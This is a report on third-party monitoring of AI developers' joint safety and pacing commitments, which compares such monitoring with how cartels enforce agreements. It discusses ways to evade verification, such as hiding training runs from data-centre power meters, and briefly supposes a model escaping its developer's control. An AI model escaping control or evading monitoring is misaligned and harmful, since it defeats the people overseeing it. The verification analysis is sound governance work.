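# Third-party monitoring of AI developers' shared commitments, and what separates protection from collusion

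## What AI developers have promised together, and who checks

In third-party monitoring of AI developers' shared commitments, an outside body (the monitor) observes whether the companies keep promises they have made together, and reports or acts on what it finds. A shared commitment is a promise about conduct that several competing developers make jointly or in matching terms, for example to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A deviation is any conduct by a party that breaks the agreement, whether or not anyone notices. Developers have made a series of shared commitments to governments since 2023, at first with no monitor. In the autumn of 2026, some developers began to accept outside checking.

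Price-fixing cartels have used outside monitors too, so using a monitor shows only that the parties want their agreement to hold, not who gains from it.

### Why a cautious developer wants its rivals bound

Suppose two AI developers each believe that three more months of testing would make their next model safer. If both wait, neither falls behind the other. If only one waits, the other releases first and takes customers, staff and investment, and the public still gets a hastily tested model. Both may therefore rush, although each would have preferred that both wait.

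*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports on "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement that asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki were among the signatories. The statement did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Experts told Nolan that the signatories turned to the government because a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less careful rivals. They said the labs want a neutral party that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

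The same fear has weakened promises that companies made individually. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model nears a danger threshold, and some cite competitors' actions as the reason. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a joint slowdown or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But every such call depends on multiple well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on identical and verifiable terms. Nobody has offered to stop first, and the proposals do not say what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

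An honest developer in the two-company example would set these conditions, but so might one that wanted to avoid promising anything. Better verification would help to distinguish them, since a company that could check its rivals and still refused could no longer use uncertainty about them as an excuse.

Promises alone are not enough. Each developer could gain by quietly breaking its word, and rivals cannot see most of the relevant conduct because it happens on internal systems. Even a developer that intends to keep the agreement may abandon it if it suspects that the others have. Credible outside confirmation that the others are still waiting removes that suspicion, and the prospect of exposure makes secret violations less attractive. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, had already proposed a five-step scheme along these lines, in which models are first tested for dangerous capabilities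 and developers coordinate a pause if one fails.

### The commitments from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, sort the eight promises under safety, security and trust:

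- On safety, the companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of faults (red-teaming) and to share information about risks with governments and one another.
- On security, they promised to guard unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities.
- On trust, they promised to mark AI-made audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and put AI to work on large social problems.

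The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company behind the frontier had promised very little. In September the White House changed the threshold to the signing company's own most advanced model. The White House never created a mechanism to monitor compliance. The signatories promised public reports but did not otherwise commit to showing the public what they had done.

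The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Leading developers voluntarily pledged to write safety frameworks, documents that set out how a company will evaluate and manage severe risks from its models. By the next summit, in Paris, Anthropic counted more than 16 companies committed to safety and security plans, and argued that governments needed to enforce the transparency of those plans. Each company writes its own framework, so a checker can hold it only to that text, which the company can revise. Anthropic retreated on pausing through such a revision, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework it first published in 2023.

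On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which went a good deal further. The law firm Holland & Knight sets out its three steps:

1. Independent evaluators would work inside each frontier developer with ongoing, employee-like access to its systems, training processes and safety practices. They would verify that the company follows its safety protocols, report incidents as they happen and assess the models themselves. Amodei's comparison was with the federal supervisors who sit inside large American banks.
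2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to development. The limits could fall on the computing power used in training, on how companies structure training runs, or on the use of AI to build better AI. Holland & Knight also describe a checkpoint version, in which a model that shows a given dangerous ability must pass set safety tests before anyone develops or deploys it further.
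3. Coordination would extend to non-democratic governments, with verified compliance and international inspection.

Most of the essay is still only a proposal. Anthropic committed itself unilaterally to the embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined the call for pacing the same day. By early December OpenAI had announced that it was allowing what the commentator Zvi, in *AI #197*, called "at least some form of embedded evaluators". The first step is now close to a shared commitment in matching terms. The second step would be a pacing agreement, in which developers agree to slow or limit the development or release of more capable models. Talks have not produced one so far. Asianet Newsable, relaying a September Bloomberg report, described several weeks of discussions among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that seemed to concern safety cooperation more than any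 slowdown.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came on 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Its full title, as Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives it, includes the phrase "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promises four layers of control:

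- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, above all in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical threats;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they uncover.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. There is nothing in the four layers about pace.

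Unlike the White House text of 2023, the Accord provides for checks, in which an auditor assesses whether a company's own controls operate as that company intends. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, and creates no statutory duty. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the terms as "police yourselves". The government has since added some pressure. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported in early December that the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The deadline speeds up the hiring but still leaves it to the companies.

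### Four positions a checker can occupy

What a checker can see depends mostly on where it stands.

Outside researchers or campaigners produce public scorecards by reading what companies publish, sometimes sending a questionnaire, and grading each company. They need nobody's permission and can publish what they like, but they see only what a company chooses to disclose.

Evaluators under contract have more access. A developer engages them to test a particular model or audit particular controls, and the contract sets what they can see. The auditor in the White House Accord will usually be an evaluator of this kind. The obvious worry is that payment could bias them, and in its 2026 survey the Future of Life Institute asked companies to state each outside evaluator's financial and governance ties to the company and commercial dependence on it.

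Embedded evaluators work inside the developer with ongoing access to its internal systems and staff. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, is the kind of group Amodei had in mind. An evaluator who is present every week could in principle notice things that never appear in a document or a test of a finished model, such as a training run unknown outside the company, though this depends heavily on the terms of access.

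Government institutes test models themselves. The US AI Safety Institute signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it examine their models directly, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that such institutes have spread to more countries. Their access also often depends on companies' consent. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a review of frontier models before release, which PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes as voluntary. But a government has other powers, while a scorecard can only embarrass a company. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI held back the full rollout of another after officials had assessed its capabilities, as Nolan recounts.

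### What the scorecards have found

Most of the public evidence on compliance comes from the weakest of these positions. In the most careful attempt, Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text, and scored all 16 signatories on each. A company got one point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6 per cent; the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

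The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for those that signed in September. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe frontier development. The scores don't show whether membership makes companies more diligent or whether large developers with big safety and publications teams are more likely to join.

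Scores on individual commitments varied far more. On protecting model weights, eleven companies scored zero. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17 and 22.9 per cent; the lower figure fits its company scores.) The average for marking AI-made content was 92 per cent, but many companies got full scores because they make no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. Membership in a government-run consortium earned all 16 companies the point for joining an information-sharing forum. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

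A zero means that the researchers found no sufficient document, so the score of 53 per cent does not show that companies broke half their promises. A company may have done the work without disclosing it, with good reason in the case of security. The scores can also err in a company's favour, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even where the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point on protecting children for its partnerships, although encryption on its platforms hinders the detection of abuse. The scores also cannot show whether a company did anything it would not have done without the promise.

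The latest AI Safety Index (July 2026) relies on expert judgement, whereas Wang and colleagues used a checklist. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators that they weighted as they saw fit. The best overall grade was a C+. No company scored above a D+ in existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced systems. The two exercises compare as follows for the six companies that later signed the White House Accord.

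| Company | Wang and colleagues: 2023 commitments met | Future of Life Institute: overall grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google | 76.7% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ (1.32) |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | not graded |
| xAI | did not sign | F (0.65) |

The gap between 83 per cent and a C is understandable, because the first score measures whether a company can document that it did what it said, and the second measures whether what it does is good enough. Compliance is only a small part of the Index, where the Seoul commitments make up one of 37 indicators. The Institute says plainly that it cannot verify what companies claim about themselves and has to assume that official reports are true, which is the basic weakness of all outside scoring. Four of the nine companies, including xAI, did not complete its survey.

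Outside scoring can therefore establish whether a company published a report or joined a forum, but it is of little use for the promises in Amodei's second step. Only someone with inside access could confirm whether a developer has kept its training runs under an agreed limit or has stopped using AI to build its next model. That person would also learn what several competitors normally keep secret from each other.

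### Where competition law comes in

A cartel is an agreement among competitors to raise prices, cut output, divide customers or otherwise limit competition for their own profit. Its members have much the same problem as the cautious developers. They all do well while everyone holds the price, but each could earn more by secretly undercutting the rest, so they too have a use for someone who can check that the others are keeping to the agreement.

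The main US law against such agreements is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover almost any business contract, so the Supreme Court has long held that the section bans only unreasonable restraints. Holland & Knight explain that courts decide what is unreasonable in two ways. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and bare agreements to restrict output, without examining their effects, because experience suggests that these agreements only stifle competition. Under the rule of reason, which applies where a restraint is part of a legitimate collaboration, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

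The legal risk depends largely on how a court classifies the agreement. A pacing agreement is, on its face, a promise among competitors to produce less or later, and Holland & Knight warn that if a court classed it as a naked restriction of output, it would probably not consider a safety justification. They expect a court to treat developers quite differently if they fund safety research together while each sets its own timetable. The developers disagree about the legal risk. Amodei's essay raised the possibility of antitrust waivers, while OpenAI's policy chief said that the current safety talks don't need them.

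The legal categories do not settle who benefits from an agreement, so this report uses two further terms. Protective monitoring enforces a restraint that benefits people outside the agreement more than the loss of competition harms them. Collusive monitoring enforces a restraint that profits the parties at outsiders' expense. Both can involve the same daily work of inspecting records, comparing them with what the parties promised, and reporting discrepancies, so outsiders may need another way to tell them apart.

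## How a monitor makes an agreement hold

A monitor makes an agreement hold by reducing what a party can expect to gain from breaking it. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) took it as close to an axiom that an agreement needs enforcement if someone could profit by violating it. In his account, enforcement consists mostly of detecting violations, because once the other sellers in a cartel know of a secret price cut, they match it and the cut is no longer profitable.

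For detection to work, someone has to observe the conduct and attribute it to a party. A power reading may show that somebody trained a model in a shared data centre without showing which tenant did it. The other parties then have to hear about it. *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication* (2025) models players who can pass an alarm only to their neighbours, and in a wide enough network the game may end before the alarm reaches everyone. Finally, the news has to trigger some correction, such as rivals going back to full competition, customers leaving or a court imposing a fine. The monitor needs no enforcement power of its own for this, as long as its report leads others to act.

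### The repeated game

Economists study such agreements as repeated games, in which the same parties face the same choice period after period. Suppose several companies agree on a restraint. While all of them keep to it, each earns c per period. A company that secretly breaks the agreement earns d, which is more than c. When the others find out, cooperation ends for good, and from then on everyone earns p, which is less than c.

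Companies value money now more than money later. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. A payoff of 1 in the period after that is worth δ² today. A patient company has a δ close to 1. The detection lag k is the number of periods for which a deviating company collects d before the others respond.

A company that always keeps the agreement earns c + δc + δ²c and so on, which adds up to

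c / (1 − δ).

A company that deviates earns d for k periods and p ever after, which adds up to

d(1 − δ^k) / (1 − δ) + δ^k · p / (1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives c ≥ d − δ^k(d − p), and rearranging gives

δ^k ≥ (d − c) / (d − p).

The numerator is the extra profit per period from cheating. The denominator is the difference between the profit from successful cheating and the profit after the agreement collapses. The left side shrinks as the lag grows, so for any given payoffs there is a longest lag the agreement can survive. Overgaard and Møllgaard (2005), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, derive the same condition for cartels in slightly different notation.

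If c = 3, d = 5 and p = 1, the fraction is 2/4, so δ^k must be at least 0.5. At δ = 0.9, the agreement holds with a lag of six periods (0.9^6 is 0.53) but not seven (0.48). At δ = 0.8, it holds with a lag of three (0.51) but not four (0.41). The table gives the total value of cheating. By comparison, the value of keeping the agreement is 30 at δ = 0.9 and 15 at δ = 0.8.

| Detection lag | Value of cheating at δ = 0.9 (keeping: 30) | Value of cheating at δ = 0.8 (keeping: 15) |
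|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 14.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 periods | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| 4 periods | 23.8 | 16.8 |
| 6 periods | 28.7 | 19.8 |
| 7 periods | 30.9 | 20.8 |

A group with a slow monitor can still make its agreement hold by asking less of its members. Stigler noticed that a cartel with weak enforcement must keep its price only slightly above the competitive level, so that members gain little by undercutting it. In the example, if the payoff from cheating were 4 instead of 5, the agreement at δ = 0.9 would survive a lag of ten periods. Likewise, a safety rule that burdens developers only a little can work with slower checking than one that burdens them a lot.

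Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee cooperation. The game has many other stable outcomes, including one in which nobody ever cooperates, so the parties still have to reach a common understanding, usually by talking.

### A hidden training run

Suppose that developers have agreed to limit the computing power each uses in training, and that one of them secretly exceeds the limit. Let a period be a month and the discount factor δ be 0.9. A payoff a year away then counts for only 28 per cent of its face value. This is steep discounting, but a company in a race may well discount the future that much.

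The lag lasts from the start of the hidden run until the rivals respond. If the monitor needs four months to notice something odd, one to establish whose run it is and one to convince the other developers, the lag is six months and the agreement barely holds. If argument about the evidence adds another month, the agreement fails. Better sensors would help little if the monitor's findings then spent half a year in a dispute procedure.

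The sensors themselves may be fast. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports on a power meter, separate from the chips, designed to detect training hidden in a workload that the operator has declared as inference (running a finished model for users). The meter's statistical test catches most long hidden training runs within a day. The strongest evasion the researchers found still escapes detection about one time in seven after a day, but it needs 93 per cent more computing power to get the same result, which also reduces the profit from cheating. With a lag of one day, the condition becomes very easy to meet. At the same monthly discounting, and with c and p as before, d could rise to about 570 before cheating became profitable.

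But a meter only works at a data centre the monitor knows about. To find hidden ones, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers inspections, information from equipment suppliers and whistleblower programmes. Inspections work less well if a developer spreads its training over many small sites, but whistleblowers or records of each chip's owners could still expose it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power, which makes it harder to say which data centres are too small to matter. A monitor could easily take many months to find an undeclared site, and might never find it.

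Overgaard and Møllgaard also work out the case in which detection is a matter of chance. Let the monitor catch a deviation with probability q in each period, and the condition becomes

δ ≥ (d − c) / ((d − c) + q(c − p)).

With the numbers above, the agreement holds at δ = 0.9 if the monitor has at least a one-in-nine chance of catching cheating each month, and at δ = 0.8 if it has at least a one-in-four chance. At one in nine, cheating would last nine months on average and the agreement still holds, yet a developer that knew it had exactly seven months before being caught would cheat. The difference is that the monitor may catch the cheating in the first month, and developers give the most weight to early losses. This is a good argument for letting an embedded evaluator look at anything on any day, rather than scheduling a thorough audit for a date everyone knows.

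### Noisy signals and false alarms

The monitor will often find ambiguous evidence, rather than clearly detecting a deviation or missing it. For example, a rival's surprisingly strong new model could come from a hidden training run or from a better algorithm.

Stigler's cartel has this difficulty because its members cannot see one another's secret discounts. Stigler thought that even inspecting the sellers' accounts gives only limited assurance, and that the members ultimately need to learn the true prices from the buyers. A seller can directly observe its customers leaving, but some customers always leave, so it has to judge whether it has lost more of them than chance would explain.

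In Stigler's illustration, a seller suspects a rival of cheating when the seller loses more customers than average by one standard deviation (a measure of ordinary scatter) and the rival picks up more than its usual share of them by a similar margin. Both happen together by luck about 10 per cent of the time. With 10 sellers and 100 customers, each of whom has a 90 per cent chance of buying again from the same seller, a cheat that stays just under this threshold can raise its sales by 5.4 per cent at the expense of any one rival, or about 50 per cent in all. If the nine rivals pool their records, the cheat can gain only about 29 per cent before they suspect it.

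Stigler warned that pooled information may be unreliable because one of the firms supplying it may be cheating. An outside monitor that collects every firm's records has an advantage here. Cheating also becomes easier to distinguish from bad luck over time. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game. Losing 20 of 50 rounds, when chance predicts 15, might be bad luck, but a player who has lost 400 of 1,000 should conclude that the die is unfair.

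A monitor can lower its threshold to catch smaller deviations, but it will then raise more false alarms. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, examine what false alarms do to a cartel. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) point out that the firms in this model have different information from those in Stigler's, where prices are private and quantities are public. Green and Porter's firms all see the market price but not how much each of the others has produced. They also can't observe changes in demand, so a low price can mean that one of them overproduced or just that buyers wanted less.

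The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume their restraint. In the equilibrium that Green and Porter describe, no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows that the others haven't. Price wars still happen, because weak demand sometimes pushes the price below the trigger. If the firms let low prices pass because they knew nobody had cheated, each could overproduce and blame weak demand, and restraint would no longer be in anyone's interest.

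In Green and Porter's example, a trade association sends its members price data every week. In any normal week the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger, and each price war lasts ten weeks. On average the firms then have 40 normal weeks followed by 10 weeks of price war, so they spend a fifth of their time punishing one another when no one has cheated. These numbers are close to those that Porter estimated from the records of an American rail freight cartel of the 1880s. If the payoff is 3 in a normal week and 1 in a price war, as in the earlier example, the false alarms reduce the average payoff from 3 to 2.6.

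Green and Porter's firms all face the same price, so they also can't tell which firm to suspect, and the punishment has to fall on all of them. A monitor who could examine each firm's output would spare the innocent firms this loss. That may be worth a good deal to the parties even if the monitor never finds a violation.

Better statistics can reduce false alarms too. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who continuously test whether the others' behaviour fits what they agreed, and who switch permanently to punishment only when the evidence is strong enough. One version of the test keeps the chance of a false alarm below a chosen level however long the game lasts, and still catches any deviation that matters to the payoffs, on average within a finite time. The test of data centre power belongs to the same statistical family. However, a monitor that waits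 for more evidence lengthens the lag, and a cheat earns d in the meantime.

### A record that strangers can consult

Large AI developers deal with one another constantly and expect to continue, whereas a medieval merchant who sold bad cloth at a fair might never see the buyer again. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) shows how a private judge with good records could make such merchants trust each other.

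In the model, two traders who deal honestly earn 1 each. One who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner takes a loss. If both cheat, both get nothing. When no two traders meet twice and nobody knows how anyone has behaved before, everybody cheats every time. But if all the traders know everyone's past behavior, honesty can survive even between people who will never meet again, because the next honest trader to meet a cheat will punish him on the victim's behalf. Honesty here requires information about the other party, and frequent dealings are just one way to get it.

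Milgrom and colleagues then add the judge, who works as follows:

1. Before trading, each party pays the judge a fee to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. If neither has one, they trade honestly. If either has one, or has failed to ask, the deal is off.
3. A trader who has asked and then suffers a fraud can pay to bring a complaint.
4. The judge finds out what happened and awards damages. Nobody can force the cheat to pay, but the judge records any refusal.

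The cheat pays up if the damages cost less than being shut out of all future trade. Damages must also be high enough to cancel the gain from cheating and to make a complaint worth the victim's trouble, so the system works only if they fall within a certain range. In Milgrom and colleagues' most demanding example, cheating pays 7 instead of 1, asking the judge costs a third of the profit on an honest trade, a complaint costs 3, and half of any payment is lost on its way to the victim. At δ = 0.9, good standing is worth two-thirds of a unit in every later period, which adds up to 6. Damages of 6 exactly cancel the cheat's gain, and the 3 that reaches the victim exactly covers the complaint, so the system only just works.

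The design also deals with a free-rider problem that the simple game leaves out. Checking a partner's history mostly helps other people, and so does reporting a fraud after the money has gone, so each trader would prefer to leave both to others. The judge hears complaints only from traders who paid to ask about their partner's history, which gives everyone a selfish reason to keep informed. A monitor of AI developers faces a similar problem, since every developer benefits from the checking but would like the others to pay for it. A public record of violations could also let companies outside the agreement help enforce it, such as a cloud provider that looks up a developer before renting it chips.

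The judge in the basic model is always honest, although Milgrom and colleagues also consider one who demands bribes. The model's historical basis is disputed. *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) re-examines the evidence on the fairs that inspired the model and finds that public authorities enforced the contracts. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts, and by the 1260s the wardens they appointed for the fairs could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Truth on the Market's *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* mentions research that casts doubt on whether the merchants' private legal code existed at all. The mathematics is unaffected, but the fairs are poor evidence that records alone kept merchants honest when much was at stake. They therefore give little support to the hope that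 a published list of violations will be enough to restrain AI developers.

### The same formula for a price and for a safety rule

Suppose four cement makers agree to keep their price high, and four AI developers agree to test every new model for three months before releasing it. For the cement makers, c is the profit at the agreed price, d is the profit of a firm that gives secret discounts, and p is the profit after a price war. For the developers, c is the profit when all of them test, d is the profit of one that secretly skips testing, and p is the profit when everyone rushes. If c, d and p are 3, 5 and 1 in both industries and δ is 0.9, both agreements hold when cheating takes six periods to detect, but fail when it takes seven.

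Suppose the cement agreement costs builders 10 in every period, and the testing rule spares the public harm worth 10. Neither figure changes the result, because the condition includes only the parties' payoffs. The same monitor, with the same records and speed, would sustain both agreements equally well, so evidence that a monitor works doesn't show whether the agreement is good.

The published theory is general in the same way. Overgaard and Møllgaard note that the firms in their model could be choosing prices, production capacity, research spending or product features. They call slow detection good from an antitrust viewpoint because it makes collusion harder to sustain. Researchers on AI verification want fast detection because, by the same inequality, it makes an agreement easier to sustain.

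Stigler, too, extended his theory beyond prices, provided the parties have a clear policy to agree on and breaches leave traces that the others can see. He gave the direction of research as one example of a matter too vague for firms to collude on. Pacing agreements could have the same problem. A limit on computing power is fairly clear, but a promise not to use AI to build better AI leaves much more room for dispute about what counts as a breach.

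The two agreements do differ in how a breakdown in cooperation affects outsiders. Green and Porter's false alarms cost the parties money in either case, but in a cartel they start a price war that gives builders cheap cement, while among developers they lead to hastily tested models that put the public at risk. Developers with a protective agreement therefore have more reason than a cartel to want a monitor that makes accurate accusations and a response to violations that doesn't end the agreement.

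### What the model leaves out

The condition does not cover how the agreement affects people outside it. Judging that effect requires looking at what the parties have promised to restrain.

The model also assumes a fixed group of identical parties. A newcomer who never signed can sell below the cartel's price, or release without the testing, without breaking any promise. No monitor can report that as a deviation, but it still takes business from the members. If newcomers push c down from 3 to 2 while d and p stay the same, the longest lag the agreement can survive at δ = 0.9 drops from six periods to two. And where the parties differ, whether the agreement holds depends on the least patient one, as Overgaard and Møllgaard point out. A developer about to run out of money may have a very low δ, and might cheat even if the monitor is fast enough to deter all the others.

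The simple game also assumes that a cheater loses its whole advantage as soon as the others respond. That is roughly right for a secret discount, because the customers can leave again. It is much less true of a hidden training run, because the developer still has the trained model after the monitor exposes it. Suppose this lead lets the cheater earn 2 per period after detection instead of 1. The fraction in the condition then rises from one-half to two-thirds, and at δ = 0.9 the agreement survives a lag of at most three months. If the cheater still earns 3 per period after detection, as much as from cooperation, cheating is the better choice however fast the monitor works. The developers would then need a correction that removes the advantage, such as keeping the model off the market.

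The most serious omission is irreversible harm. The whole argument relies on deterrence, in which a party behaves well now because it fears losses later. If a single hidden run could produce a model that escapes its developer's control or helps someone make a biological weapon, those losses come too late to help the victims, and a developer that underestimates the danger will also underestimate the losses beforehand. Deterrence also doesn't prevent accidental violations. In these cases, the monitor has to find the run while there is still time to stop it. A meter that raises the alarm within a day could do that for a run lasting several weeks, but a six-month lag would be too long, even though the example agreement can survive one at δ = 0.9.

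## How cartel monitors have worked

The models represent a monitor as little more than a detection lag or a probability. Real cartels had to decide who would do the monitoring, which figures to collect and what to do when a member sold too much. Much of the detail survives in court judgments, competition authorities' decisions and, for one American cartel, an executive's private notes.

### Counting one another's sales

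Lysine is an amino acid that farmers add to pig and poultry feed. In the early 1990s its five main producers ran a worldwide cartel, which is the main example in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011). The producers agreed on prices and gave each firm a sales quota, which in 1992 ranged from 73,500 tons for Ajinomoto to 6,000 for Cheil. Buyers negotiated privately with each seller, so no producer could see what the others charged or sold. Each month, the companies therefore phoned or mailed their sales volumes to Kanji Mimoto of Ajinomoto, who compiled them in a spreadsheet that the cartel received at its quarterly meetings. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from those that had sold less than theirs.

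The citric acid cartel of 1991 to 1995 had almost the same arrangement. An executive at Hoffmann-La Roche collected the monthly figures and phoned the results back to the members, and any company that exceeded its quota one year had to buy from the others the next. At a meeting in November 1991, the members worked out that Haarmann & Reimer should buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland, and it seems to have done so.

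Unlike the price wars of the repeated game, this correction falls only on the firm that sold too much, pays the firms that sold too little, and leaves the agreement in place. It also looks innocent, because producers in these industries often bought from one another anyway. The practice was not new. Under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, a country that exceeded its quota paid four dollars per excess ton into a common fund, and a country that fell short received two dollars per missing ton.

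Harrington and Skrzypacz ask why anyone in such a scheme would report honestly. Suppose each of four firms pays 3 for every ton of sales it reports, split equally among the other three. A firm that takes a one-ton order from a rival pays 3 and loses the 1 it would have received if the rival had made the sale. Winning the order therefore costs it 4 on top of the cost of production, which makes undercutting much less attractive. With n firms and a payment of z per ton, the extra cost is nz/(n − 1). Each firm then charges what it would in ordinary competition if its costs were that much higher, so the cartel can choose z to get the price it wants.

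The payment also gives firms a reason to underreport sales. In the model, lower total reported sales make the cartel more likely to break up, so a firm that hides a ton saves z but risks its future cartel profits. Overreporting is unprofitable too, because the cartel may also break up if total reported sales exceed what buyers could possibly have wanted.

Honest reporting then holds if the firms are patient and demand is fairly steady. In the simplest version, where μ is average total demand and M is the highest it can be, the condition is

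μ / (M − μ) > n − 1.

With two firms, average demand must be more than half the maximum, and with five it must be more than 80 per cent. Harrington and Skrzypacz think this is realistic for commodities like lysine, since firms can foresee most changes in demand. But even an honest cartel will sometimes break up after a weak month, much as Green and Porter's cartel has price wars even when nobody has cheated. This part of the model has the least historical support, as there is little evidence that cartel members ever discussed what would make them stop colluding.

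Companies did not always give their cartels honest reports. Cheil later told the European Commission that it had given the other lysine producers misleading figures. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the lysine cartel's auditors, although its own executive kept the scorecard. In the citric acid cartel, Hoffmann-La Roche added its figure after hearing everyone else's. The lysine cartel still largely succeeded, and citric acid producers kept very close to their planned output.

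An auditor can help with only part of this problem. Harrington and Skrzypacz point out that a firm can prove a sale with an invoice but has no document to prove that it made no others. An auditor could likewise use an AI developer's logs to confirm the training runs it had declared, but not to rule out others.

### AC-Treuhand, the cartel's hired outsider

Cartel members who distrusted one another's figures could pay an outsider to check them. The citric acid cartel used Swiss auditors, although Harrington and Skrzypacz say such checks were not typical and that they know of no documented case in a domestic US cartel. The outside firm best documented in legal records is AC-Treuhand, a consultancy in Zurich. Much of its business was ordinary. It administered professional associations and non-profit organisations, gathered market data for them, and audited the reported figures at the participants'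 premises.

The consultancy AC-Treuhand also worked for the producers of organic peroxides, chemicals used in making plastics and rubber. *Cartel bargaining and monitoring* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) describes how it organised meetings, closely monitored each producer's sales by country and mediated disputes between members. In December 2003 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, held AC-Treuhand liable together with the producers but fined it only a symbolic amount. The EU's General Court confirmed in 2008 that the ban on cartels applies to consultancies that assist them.

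The second case concerned heat stabilisers, additives that protect plastics during processing. Producers of two kinds of stabiliser had fixed prices, divided up sales and customers, and exchanged confidential data. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015) records that from December 1993 until 2000 the consultancy organised and took an active part in meetings for both groups, collected sales data and supplied it to the producers, offered to moderate when there was tension, and encouraged compromise. The producers paid it for this work. According to PYMNTS's *Brussels Court of Justice rules against cartel facilitators*, the consultancy hosted the regular cartel meetings at its offices. In November 2009 the Commission imposed two fines of €174,000, one for each cartel.

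AC-Treuhand appealed, arguing that the essence of a cartel is that firms give up their freedom to compete, and that it could not have done so because it sold neither heat stabilisers nor anything on a related market. It also said that when the cartels were running, no court had yet condemned such conduct. The first argument persuaded Advocate General Wahl, who gave the Court of Justice an independent opinion before it ruled. Mondaq's *Advocate General Wahl issues opinion on liability of cartel facilitators* reports that he recommended setting aside the judgment against the firm.

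The Court rejected the appeal in October 2015, mainly for these reasons:

- The treaty bans agreements that distort competition, and its wording does not limit the ban to firms active on the affected market. The Court had long applied it to agreements that restrict the commercial conduct of only one party.
- A firm is liable if it intended to contribute to the common aims of the participants and knew what the others were doing, or could have foreseen it and accepted the risk. The very purpose of AC-Treuhand's contracts was to achieve the cartels' aims, and it knew this, so its services were not merely peripheral.
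- If the ban did not reach such firms, the authorities could not stop someone from actively helping a cartel whenever the helper worked in a different market.
- A professional firm should have foreseen the risk, if necessary by taking legal advice. The Commission had already found against a consultancy in a 1980 case about Italian glass.

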